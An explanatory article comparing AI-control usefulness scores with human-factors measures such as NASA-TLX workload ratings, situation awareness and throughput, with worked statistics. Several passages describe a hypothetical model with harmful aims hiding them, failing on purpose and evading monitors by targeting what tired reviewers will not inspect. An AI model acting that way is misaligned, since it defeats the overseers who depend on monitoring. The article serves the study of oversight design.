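# Usefulness scores in AI control compared with human-factors measures of workload and productivity

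## What are usefulness scores and human-factors measures for?

Usefulness scores measure how much work an AI model still gets done while people or software check it. They come from AI control, a young branch of AI safety research. Human-factors measures describe what the work demands of the person. They come from an older field, which has studied pilots, plant operators and other people who work with machines since the Second World War. Both now apply when a person supervises a capable AI model that writes code and runs commands.

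### Safety and usefulness

AI control is the study of how to keep a capable AI model safe to use even if it has harmful aims. Developers train their models to behave well, and control researchers plan for cases where that training fails. *AI Control*, an overview by Redwood Research, which introduced the idea, defines a controlled AI as one that cannot cause damage even when its aims are badly wrong. Researchers can therefore measure what the model can get past the checks without having to find out what it wants, which is difficult because a model with bad aims would have reason to hide them.

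Usefulness scores come from control evaluations, which test whether a monitoring arrangement would stay safe if the model were trying to cause harm, and how much useful work it still allows. A monitoring arrangement is a set of checks, by people or software, on an AI model's work. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the test as a game in which one team builds models that try to do damage and the other runs the checks. Researchers call the capable model that does the work the untrusted model because it might try to cause harm.

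A control evaluation measures safety and usefulness. Safety is the chance that the arrangement catches a harmful act before it succeeds. *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026) defines usefulness as the fraction of the untrusted model's capability that remains under monitoring when the model behaves honestly. In practice, this is the share of tasks solved under monitoring divided by the share the model solves alone.

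Control evaluations need a usefulness score alongside the safety score because switching the model off would prevent all harm but also get no useful work done. UK AISI therefore lists finding the best balance between usefulness and safety among the field's open tasks. A usefulness score shows how much of the model's usefulness is lost to safety. Given two arrangements that catch harm equally well, a company would choose the one that leaves more of the model's ability intact. If every safe arrangement took away too much of that ability, the company might well run the model with fewer checks.

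### The person at the controls

Human-factors research began with a different concern, which was how well people could operate military equipment. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) traces some of the earliest experiments to the Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge, where a group under Sir Frederick Bartlett started work in 1939 on the design of equipment for aircraft and armoured forces. Norman Mackworth, a member of the group, studied vigilance, or how well people keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the United States, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated a series of runway crashes of the B-17 bomber and found that pilots were confusing the flap and landing gear controls, which were close together and similarly shaped. Calling this pilot error would have been accurate but unhelpful. Chapanis's remedy was to give the controls different shapes.

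Human-factors specialists kept examining the job before blaming the person as they moved into new workplaces. A collection of presidential addresses from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society lists aerospace, human-computer interaction and the control of nuclear power stations among the subjects that drove the field's growth.

Automation meanwhile shifted the job towards supervising machines. The engineer Thomas Sheridan distinguished direct teleoperation, where a person controls a distant machine by hand, from supervisory control, where a computer does the moment-to-moment steering and the person directs and watches it. *Humanwashing* (2026) revives this distinction in a critique of the phrase "human in the loop". A person in the supervisory role is an operator, someone who supervises, reviews or approves what an automated system does. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived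 Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* gives air traffic management, mining, medical supervision and emergency dispatching as examples of work in which people now watch screens for abnormal events.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mostly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations, found that operators still have to monitor the automatic system and take over (or call someone more experienced) when it goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that a designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate everything possible and leave operators the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Drawing on Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an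 hour when very little happens.

### Workload, situation awareness and throughput

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, and *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 68 definitions in the literature. Some define workload by the task itself, others by the effort a person spends on it, and a smaller group by performance, for instance as the time a task requires divided by the time available. The concept grew out of human-factors research in the 1970s and 1980s, which was concerned with the mental load on pilots of automated aircraft. The standard instrument, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), dates from the same period. It is a questionnaire in which people rate six aspects of the workload they have just experienced. According to *Synthetic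 TLX* (2026), the NASA-TLX appeared in nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, the main gathering for research on human-computer interaction.

A low workload is not always a good sign. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, in which both overloaded and bored people make more mistakes. An arrangement that left a reviewer with almost nothing to do could be worse than one that kept the reviewer moderately busy.

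Situation awareness is knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This condenses a definition that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1988 and that UC San Diego's *Situational Awareness* reproduces. Bainbridge had already described the same thing in operators who ran a plant by hand. They would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching, and who has to act within seconds of an alarm, has no time to prepare this way.

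Throughput is the amount of finished, acceptable work per unit of time. The amount of output alone doesn't show whether the work is acceptable. Software teams sometimes report how much AI-written code they have released with a human check still in place, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects that this figure doesn't show how deeply anyone reviewed the code or whether the check ever changed a decision. It also doesn't show the number of escaped defects, which are errors that pass all checks and reach whoever uses the work. Checking can also cancel out the gain from automation. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

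These measures do not rise and fall together. According to research reviewed in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but it also reduces situation awareness and makes recovery worse when the automation fails. An organisation would see only the improvement while the automation was working.

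### Failure by accident and failure on purpose

A usefulness score measures how much of its ability a model keeps under monitoring. Human-factors researchers study what the work demands of people and whether those people can still step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter with no bearing on the quality of the system. If this is right, these human-factors concerns have had little influence on how companies build AI agents. It is a position paper, but the usefulness score fits its description, since the score contains no term for the reviewer.

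Human-factors researchers and control researchers also have different failures in mind. Bainbridge's paper deals with faults, such as a process drifting out of tolerance, a controller breaking down or an alarm system no longer working. She warned that an automatic controller may camouflage a fault by correcting for the drift until the drift is beyond correction. But the controller isn't hiding the fault on purpose, and she advised designers to make automatic systems fail obviously. An engineer can build a boiler controller to follow that rule, but nobody can count on a model to fail obviously when it may be failing on purpose.

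Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities in AI safety, draws nearly the same distinction. Engineers usually use "control" to mean keeping a running system on course despite disturbances and uncertainty. With highly capable AI, researchers must also plan for systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them.

A reviewer's lapse of attention is therefore a different problem in AI control than in human-factors research. Accidental errors occur whether or not the reviewer is tired, and a random half of the work will contain about half of them. A model with harmful aims might not spread its errors so evenly. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent could hide problem behaviour by predicting what its overseer was unlikely to inspect. Human-factors researchers see a worn-out operator as a sign of a badly designed job and a likely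 source of accidents. Control researchers have to treat the operator's tiredness as a weakness that the untrusted model might exploit, even though usefulness as defined above would not measure it.

### One day with a coding agent

Suppose a developer spends a working day supervising a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands with little help. The agent has twenty tasks. It sometimes stops to ask permission to run a command or modify the code, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes as a typical moment. When the agent finishes a task, the developer accepts its changes or sends them back.

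If the agent would have solved 16 of the tasks alone, and 14 of those solutions pass the day's checks, its usefulness is 14/16, or about 88%. A real control evaluation would measure this on a set of test tasks, because on a working day nobody knows what the agent would have solved unsupervised. The score would be the same whether the developer approved the changes within an hour or was still reviewing them at nine at night.

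*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) opens with two arrangements, one that sends five of a coding agent's actions a day to a human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. The reviewer's day would be very different under each, but both arrangements earn the same usefulness score if the same tasks get solved in the end. The paper relies on modelling and has no human subjects, but this point doesn't require an experiment. Many of the five hundred would presumably be false alarms, harmless actions that a check flags as suspicious. Each false alarm adds latency, the delay before an action or a result can go ahead, and takes a little of the developer's attention.

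A human-factors researcher would give the developer a NASA-TLX form at the end of the day, and it might show high mental demand even if an agent had reduced the developer's overall workload. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, while 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half reported both. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers wrote their own questions rather than using an established scale, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. The two findings are compatible because an agent can save a developer hours of typing but leave the part that requires thought, which is understanding code the developer didn't write.

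To measure situation awareness, a researcher interrupts the developer's work with a factual question, called a situation-awareness probe, and scores the answer against the true state of the system. The researcher might ask which files the agent has changed since lunch, or what command it last ran. A careful reviewer could get the first right and the second wrong. Among the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

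To calculate throughput, the researcher divides the number of changes the developer accepted by the number of hours, then waits, because some changes may turn out to be broken later. The researcher could use the logs to get a fuller picture of the reviewing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, how long a reviewer spends on each request, how often reviewers override the system, and the share of planted errors they catch. A developer who approved a request every four seconds would look productive in approvals per hour, but the time spent on each request would be alarmingly short.

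After a year of reviewing code and hardly ever writing it, the developer might be less able to do the work, or to judge it, without the agent's help. Researchers call this loss deskilling. It would not appear in any of the day's figures, because a day is too short to see it. This raises the question of which drawbacks of monitoring the usefulness score and each of the human-factors measures miss.

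## How is a usefulness score calculated, and what does it leave out?

A usefulness score is one count of solved tasks divided by another, and most of what it leaves out follows from what researchers include in those counts. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research established this approach in 2023, when they tested both how safe monitoring arrangements were and how much useful work the arrangements allowed.

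### The ratio and its rescaled form

Suppose an untrusted model solves 80 of 100 test tasks when it works alone, and 72 under a monitoring arrangement. Then:

usefulness = 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90

A usefulness score of 0.90 means that the model solves 90% as many tasks under monitoring as it does alone, but the ratio doesn't show how many tasks that is. A model that goes from 80 tasks to 72 under monitoring gets the same score as one that goes from 20 to 18, although the first solves eight fewer tasks and the second only two fewer. Researchers who publish the ratio should also publish both counts.

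A score of zero on this scale means that nothing at all was solved. Few developers would ever be that badly off, because most have a weaker model that they trust. In Redwood's experiments the untrusted model was GPT-4 and the trusted one was GPT-3.5. A developer who refused to touch the untrusted model could still hand every task to the trusted one. If the trusted model solves 40 of the 100 tasks, it makes some sense to start the scale at 40:

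rescaled usefulness = (72 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.80

Both scores are calculated from the same 72 solved tasks. The eight lost tasks are a tenth of the 80 that the untrusted model solves alone, but a fifth of the 40 that it adds to what the trusted model can solve. The rescaled score therefore depends heavily on the choice of trusted model. If the trusted model solved 60 tasks and the arrangement still solved 72, the score would be 0.60. If the trusted model solved 75, the score would fall below zero, because the developer would solve more tasks by using the trusted model alone.

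For this reason, a plain score isn't directly comparable with a rescaled one. If one team reports 0.90 on the plain scale and another, with the same models and tasks, reports 0.85 on the rescaled scale, the second team has solved more tasks (74 compared with 72) despite its lower score. A reader needs the trusted model's own result to convert between the scales. If *u* is the plain score and *t* is the trusted model's total divided by the untrusted model's (here 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5), the rescaled score is (*u* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*). Two rescaled scores also aren't safely comparable if the teams used different trusted models.

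### How much of the score is luck

A second batch of 100 tasks, equally hard on average, would give somewhat different counts. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. *Conditional Relative Risk* (2023), a paper on medical statistics, writes out the formula for a ratio of two independent proportions. It works on the logarithm of the ratio. If *m* is the share of tasks solved under monitoring, *a* the share solved alone, and *n* the number of tasks in each condition, the interval is:

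ln(*m* ÷ *a*) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − *m*) ÷ (*n* × *m*) + (1 − *a*) ÷ (*n* × *a*)]

With 72 and 80 out of 100, the square root is about 0.08. Converting back from logarithms gives an interval from about 0.77 to 1.05, so the arrangement might be losing almost a quarter of the model's ability or none of it. With 1,000 tasks in each condition, the interval would shrink to between 0.86 and 0.95. The rescaled score is less certain because the same sampling errors are divided by 40 instead of 80. If all three counts come from separate batches of 100 tasks, a similar approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.07 around the score of 0.80.

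Running both conditions on the same 100 tasks usually narrows the interval, because a hard batch lowers both counts and much of its effect cancels in the ratio. How much cancels depends on how many tasks the model solves in both conditions. Suppose it solves 70 tasks in both, ten only when alone and two only under monitoring. The method that Hirji and Fagerland (2011) apply to matched patients in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.98, which excludes 1, the ratio if monitoring had no effect. If the model instead solves 52 tasks in both, 28 only when alone and 20 only under monitoring, the totals are still 80 and 72, but the interval runs from 0.75 to 1.08, slightly wider than with separate batches.

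To work out the error in a paired test, a reader therefore needs both the two totals and the number of tasks the model solved in one condition but failed in the other. Researchers often get this wrong. Hirji and Fagerland found that only nine of 20 medical studies that described themselves as matched had calculated and reported the confidence interval correctly.

Control evaluations should have a large overlap, since the same model does the work in both conditions. Chance reduces the overlap, because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions, and found that it was typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons of models. Researchers can reduce it by running each task several times and averaging the results. For a coding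 test with 164 problems, Wang calculated that an unpaired comparison of two models with scores near 50% could reliably detect only a difference of 11 percentage points or more. Pairing the results question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowered it to between 2 and 4.

A researcher learns much more from one attempt at each of a hundred tasks than from ten attempts at each of ten. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that standard errors (the usual measure of sampling noise) can more than triple once the calculation allows for repeated attempts at the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends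 that researchers publish the standard error of each score and, when they compare models, the differences between scores and the standard errors of those differences. This advice suits usefulness scores because the difference between two arrangements that score 0.90 and 0.87 on 100 tasks may be due only to noise.

### Costs outside the ratio

Researchers measure usefulness while the model behaves honestly, because they want to know how much the checks interfere with honest work. The score does not indicate how much work would get done if the model were attempting sabotage and the checks kept stopping it.

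Even for honest work, the score reflects interference only when it leaves a task unsolved. A false alarm that only delays the agent leaves the score unchanged. If the check permanently blocks a harmless command and the agent can't find another way, the task counts as a failure. Checks can also raise the score, even above 1, by catching honest mistakes the model would otherwise have left in.

The ratio also leaves out the reviewer's time. At two minutes for each of the 100 tasks, reviewing takes three hours and 20 minutes. At 30 minutes each, it takes 50 hours, which is more than a working week. If the model solves 72 tasks, the score is 0.90 in both cases. The ratio doesn't count the computing needed for a second model to read everything the first one does, either. Formulas for time saved do subtract checking and waiting, though a score that anyone can work out from two counts has some merit.

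Delays and extra computing can still affect the score if the test limits the time or computing allowed for each task. Suppose each task has a one-hour limit and approvals take 20 minutes. A task that needs 45 minutes of work will then run out of time and count as unsolved. With a three-hour limit, the same delay would not affect the score. A cap on computing can have the same effect. Readers therefore need to know the limits, because under generous ones a slow arrangement can score as well as a fast one.

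Redwood's experiments limit the use of trusted, high-quality human labour. This is a sensible way to compare protocols within one experiment, because none of them can score higher by using more of the reviewers' time. A company would still have to find out separately what that labour costs, and it could not fairly compare the score with one from an experiment that allowed reviewers twice as much time.

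### What counts as solved

In coding tests a task usually counts as solved if the code passes a set of automatic tests. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, published a study of how often maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, would agree. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from three of the projects. METR asked them to review as they normally would and didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

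The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of these had poor style or didn't follow the project's standards. Others broke another part of the software or failed to fix the original problem. The automatic grader seems to have rarely rejected valid solutions. In a small side check of 27 problems, METR found only one where it had.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR tried to adjust for this by also having them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR then divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68%, so a score of 100% meant the AI's changes were accepted as often as the human-written ones. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate, compared with about 35 points before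 it.

The 24-point gap is not a current figure. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* pointed out that newer models were already in use when the study appeared. Each agent had only one attempt, with no chance to revise after feedback as a human developer usually would, and METR thought better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points in one to 43 in another. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

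A lenient grader doesn't necessarily distort the usefulness score, because it inflates both counts. Suppose maintainers would accept half of all passing work, whether or not the model was monitored. The 80 solved tasks would become 40 and the 72 would become 36, so the score would still be 36 ÷ 40, or 0.90. The score stays the same only if maintainers would accept the same share of passing work in both cases. If the grader instead overstated both success rates by the same number of percentage points, the score would change. For example, subtracting 24 from each count gives 48 ÷ 56, or about 0.86.

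If monitoring changes the acceptance rate, the score can be badly wrong. Say that maintainers accept half of the passing work when the model works alone, but 60% of it under monitoring, perhaps because a reviewer has been sending back careless code. About 43 acceptable solutions then come out of the monitored condition against 40 from the model alone, and the corrected score is 1.08. If the rate under monitoring falls to 40%, the corrected score is 0.72. In general:

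corrected usefulness = measured usefulness × (acceptance rate under monitoring ÷ acceptance rate alone)

The rate might well fall if a weaker model rewrites some of the code. Redwood tested arrangements in which the weaker, trusted model edited the untrusted model's work, and those edits could plausibly leave code that passes the tests but that a maintainer wouldn't want. METR's results give some reason to worry about mixing models, since the unadjusted acceptance rates varied from roughly a third to a half of the automatic pass rates. A control researcher could test this by asking maintainers to review a sample of passing work from both conditions, without telling them which was which.

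A maintainer's approval isn't proof of good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 that maintainers had accepted, nine produced no significant improvement or made performance worse. Maintainers also reject sound work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) records cases in which they refused on principle to review AI-written code, or closed a proposed change because it looked AI-generated. METR hid authorship from maintainers, which should have reduced this problem, although they might still have guessed.

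### The choice of baseline

A usefulness score compares the monitored model with the same model working alone. Studies of people who work with AI often use the person alone as the baseline, and some researchers use whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. The same result can be a loss against one baseline and a gain against another.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To combine experiments with different scoring systems, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI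 was better.

Two tasks from one experiment in the collection show both patterns. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it. A more recent trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested 70 clinicians on diagnosis with and without a language model. The table uses the trial's results for clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, and its last three columns divide the combined score by each possible baseline.

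| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Against AI alone | Against person alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Diagnosis | 90% | 75% | 85% | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.94 |

A vendor could truthfully tell a hospital that the diagnosis system raised clinicians' accuracy by about ten points. But anyone arguing for replacing the clinicians could point out that the AI scored five points higher without them, although that difference was not statistically significant.

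The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) draws on 420 papers and covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure is larger than the 0.23 found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the results do not show that the problem has grown. That figure also rests on much less evidence than the size of the collection suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work by hand.

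Part of the loss may come from the way researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Results were somewhat better where people had feedback, but the evidence was tentative, and no study had given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to test its effect. A reviewer who approves an AI's code may similarly lack feedback, since a hidden flaw might not be discovered for months, if ever.

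These findings apply only partly to AI control. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, whereas a reviewer who monitors a model may only approve or block what it has done. The experiments also measured task performance, not the prevention of deliberate harm. Still, adding a person lowered performance in the experiments where the AI was stronger, and developers use an untrusted model because it is more capable than the alternatives, so it would not be surprising if human review reduced usefulness somewhat.

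The model alone is a reasonable baseline for measuring how much usefulness safety measures take away. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether to use the model at all, because a company that considers the model too dangerous to run unmonitored can't choose that option. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly accept the person alone as a useful comparison for work that nobody can fully automate for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If the company's own staff would solve 50 of the 100 tasks, an arrangement that solves 72 is a clear improvement. If they would solve 85, the company would get more done without the AI, but the usefulness score would still be 0.90.

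## How does NASA-TLX measure workload, and what do its scores mean?

The usefulness score leaves out how hard reviewers worked. Researchers usually measure this by asking the reviewers, most often with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed it over three years, drawing on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how well the person did the work. For example, two reviewers might both score 50, even though one read every line of an agent's code and the other read a tenth of it.

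### Six ratings and fifteen choices

People fill in the questionnaire during a task or straight after it. They mark a rating on each of six scales, and researchers convert each mark to a number from 0 to 100. To set the weights, people then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the scale in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times a person chose it, from 0 to 5.

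Suppose the developer who spent a day supervising a coding agent gave these answers:

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task required | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform as they did | 70 | 3 | 210 |
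| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | How successful they think they were (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity the task required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score divides the last column by the number of choices, and the unweighted score is the plain average of the six ratings:

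weighted score = 970 ÷ 15 = 64.7

unweighted score = 310 ÷ 6 = 51.7

Physical demand accounts for most of the 13-point gap. Its rating of 10 counts for a sixth of the unweighted average but does not affect the weighted score.

A high number on the performance scale means poor performance. The other five scales run from low to high, but this one runs from good to poor because Hart and Staveland expected better performance to go with lower workload. They warned that people could easily confuse the two ends when giving their ratings aloud. If the developer was delighted with the day's work but marked 90 instead of 10, the score would be too high by 10.7 points if weighted and 13.3 points if unweighted.

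Hart and Staveland added the weights because people define workload differently and because different tasks are hard for different reasons. According to NASA's manual, people disagree much less in the resulting scores than when they give a single overall rating. But Babaei and colleagues cite a later analysis that put this improvement down to averaging several ratings, with or without weights. The 15 choices also restrict the weights in an odd way. Someone who chooses consistently always ends up with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the most important scale counts for exactly a third of the score, even if it was nearly the whole of the workload. (The developer's weights include two ties, which can only happen if some of the choices went in a circle, such as temporal demand over effort, effort over frustration, and frustration over temporal demand.)

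Many researchers now skip the weights. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared weighted and unweighted scores. The unweighted score was more sensitive in some, less in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that researchers could use either. Babaei and colleagues describe the unweighted version as the recommended one. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues instead that leaving out the weights distorts the measure and makes published results hard to compare.

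Either method works within one study if the researchers use it consistently and report which one they used. If one company reported a weighted score of 64.7 and another an unweighted score of 51.7, a reader would see a 13-point difference even though the two developers had given identical answers. Many researchers don't report which method they used. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from the CHI conference and found that 14 specified the unweighted version and two specified the weighted one. Most of the others gave too little detail to tell. In 14 papers, the researchers had also altered the scales, for instance by reducing them to seven points.

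### High and low scores

A score of 64.7 is above average, but the average covers very different kinds of work. Babaei and colleagues cite one review of 556 papers in which scores centred on 42, and another of 237 papers in which they ranged from about 6 to 88. The second review included two groups who had done nothing except wait. They scored 12.0 and 14.8, so people can score well above zero without doing a task.

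Nobody has established a score above which workload is too high. Hart calls this threshold a "redline" and thought in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from one. Twenty years later, *Synthetic TLX* also reports no universal threshold. One difficulty is that people judge a task against their own experience, including whatever they were doing just before. Scores also depend on the rating format. Hart and Staveland found that people rated the same tasks seven points higher on a computer than on paper, although the pattern across tasks was almost identical. They also found that people disagreed about absolute levels of workload but ranked tasks in much the same order.

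Given these findings, scores are best compared when the same people try two arrangements and fill in the same form after each. If a company's reviewers averaged 62 under one monitoring arrangement and 45 under another, that would be reasonable evidence that they found the second less demanding. It would not show that 45 was acceptable, or that a rival company whose reviewers averaged 55 was treating its reviewers worse.

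NASA-TLX scores also don't support percentage comparisons, because the scale has no true zero. A rise from 60 to 80 doesn't mean that workload rose by a third. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so a ten-point rise may represent a different increase in workload near the ends of the scale than in the middle.

A single score can't show how the workload was spread over the day. A reviewer who has one very demanding half-hour and seven quiet hours has a high peak workload but a low average. Another who is moderately busy all day may have a lower peak but a much higher accumulated workload, which is the average multiplied by the time. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates these quantities, and note that nobody knows how much each one influences a person's rating. Hart and Staveland also warn that people can only rate what they remember,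 so a form that a developer fills in at nine at night may describe the evening's reviews better than the morning's.

### Can anyone add the six ratings together?

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, conclude that the overall score is meaningless with or without weights, and advise analysts to examine each scale separately. They found that, for groups of people, analysts can usually treat each scale as an interval scale, on which a ten-point step means the same amount everywhere, as it does on a thermometer. This result is more favorable to the single scales than the S-shaped curve would suggest. For an individual, the ratings only give an order, so 80 is more than 60 but nobody can say how much more.

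In measurement theory, a conclusion is "meaningless" if it depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose reviewers rate mental demand at 80 and frustration at 20 under arrangement A, and at 60 and 50 under arrangement B. The average of the two scales is 50 for A and 55 for B, so B looks more demanding. But there is no reason to think that a point of frustration adds exactly as much to workload as a point of mental demand. If it adds half as much, halving the frustration scores gives averages of 45 for A and 42.5 for B, and A looks more demanding. NASA-TLX does weight the scales, but it sets the weights by counting how often a person chooses each scale over another, and someone who sees a slight difference between two scales makes the same choice as someone who sees an enormous one.

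Separate ratings are also more useful to a manager, who can act on a high frustration rating more easily than on a total of 52. Hart counts this among the questionnaire's strengths. But Babaei and colleagues criticise 20 of the 75 papers they reviewed for comparing the separate scales without calculating the overall score. They argue that Hart and Staveland chose the scales because they correlated with workload, which doesn't make them components of it. The scales also overlap. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, ratings of mental demand and effort had a correlation of 0.76, so high ratings on both are closer to one finding than to two. Researchers could avoid most of this dispute by publishing all six ratings alongside the total.

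The overall score can still be defended on practical grounds. Lenders use credit scores, which combine quite different facts about a borrower, because the scores help predict who will repay. A workload score might likewise be useful if it predicts errors or exhaustion, even if it doesn't measure any one thing inside the person. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock call this an operational approach and contrast it with a representational one, in which the numbers stand for something real. They consider both because questionnaires, bodily signals and task performance often indicate different levels of workload, so they may not all measure the same thing.

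The practical defence is reasonable, but it requires evidence that the scores predict something, and the scale's popularity isn't that evidence. Babaei and colleagues report De Winter's 2014 suggestion that NASA-TLX may owe its dominance more to an early lead and NASA's name than to its accuracy. If prediction is the score's only justification, researchers also have less excuse for altering the procedure, since evidence about one version may not apply to another.

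### A test with a one-key keyboard

Babaei and colleagues tested whether NASA-TLX could detect a difference in difficulty. Participants typed sentences using only the space bar, which they pressed when a moving highlight reached the right group of letters. The highlight moved once a second for one group and twice a second for the other. The researchers analysed results from 98 people. Each character took an average of 11.8 highlight moves at the faster speed and 5.6 at the slower speed. Yet the group with the harder, faster version gave an average score of 48, and the other group 52, a difference that was not statistically significant.

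The scores also correlated only weakly with other measures. The correlation was 0.23 with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, a newer 17-item workload scale, and −0.23 with typing performance, so people who reported more workload tended to type slightly more slowly. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Babaei and colleagues advise against using either questionnaire to predict performance.

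This was a hard test for NASA-TLX because each person tried only one speed and had nothing to compare it with, which Babaei and colleagues acknowledge can make the ratings less sensitive. The two versions may also have been closer in difficulty than they appear. Typing a character took an average of 11.8 moves at two moves a second, which works out to 5.9 seconds, and 5.6 moves at one move a second, which works out to 5.6 seconds. Since these times are nearly the same, it is not very surprising that the two groups reported similar workloads.

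Hart and Staveland had better results when the same six men did 13 different tasks. In one task, a simulation of supervisory control, average workload ratings ranged from 47 to 73 as the researchers varied the difficulty. The sample was small, and the researchers had designed the questionnaire themselves. Still, the two experiments together suggest that NASA-TLX is better for comparing tasks done by the same people than for comparing groups or predicting performance.

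### When an agent does the work

Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, used NASA-TLX to compare two modes of the commercial coding tool GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor and an agent. They gave 24 developers tasks that involved getting to know an existing codebase, with help from one of the modes. Compared with the assistant, the agent cut average task time by 61.7% and the NASA-TLX score by 57.4%, but it didn't significantly improve the correctness of the code. Interaction records showed that developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, which raised concerns about over-reliance and loss of skill.

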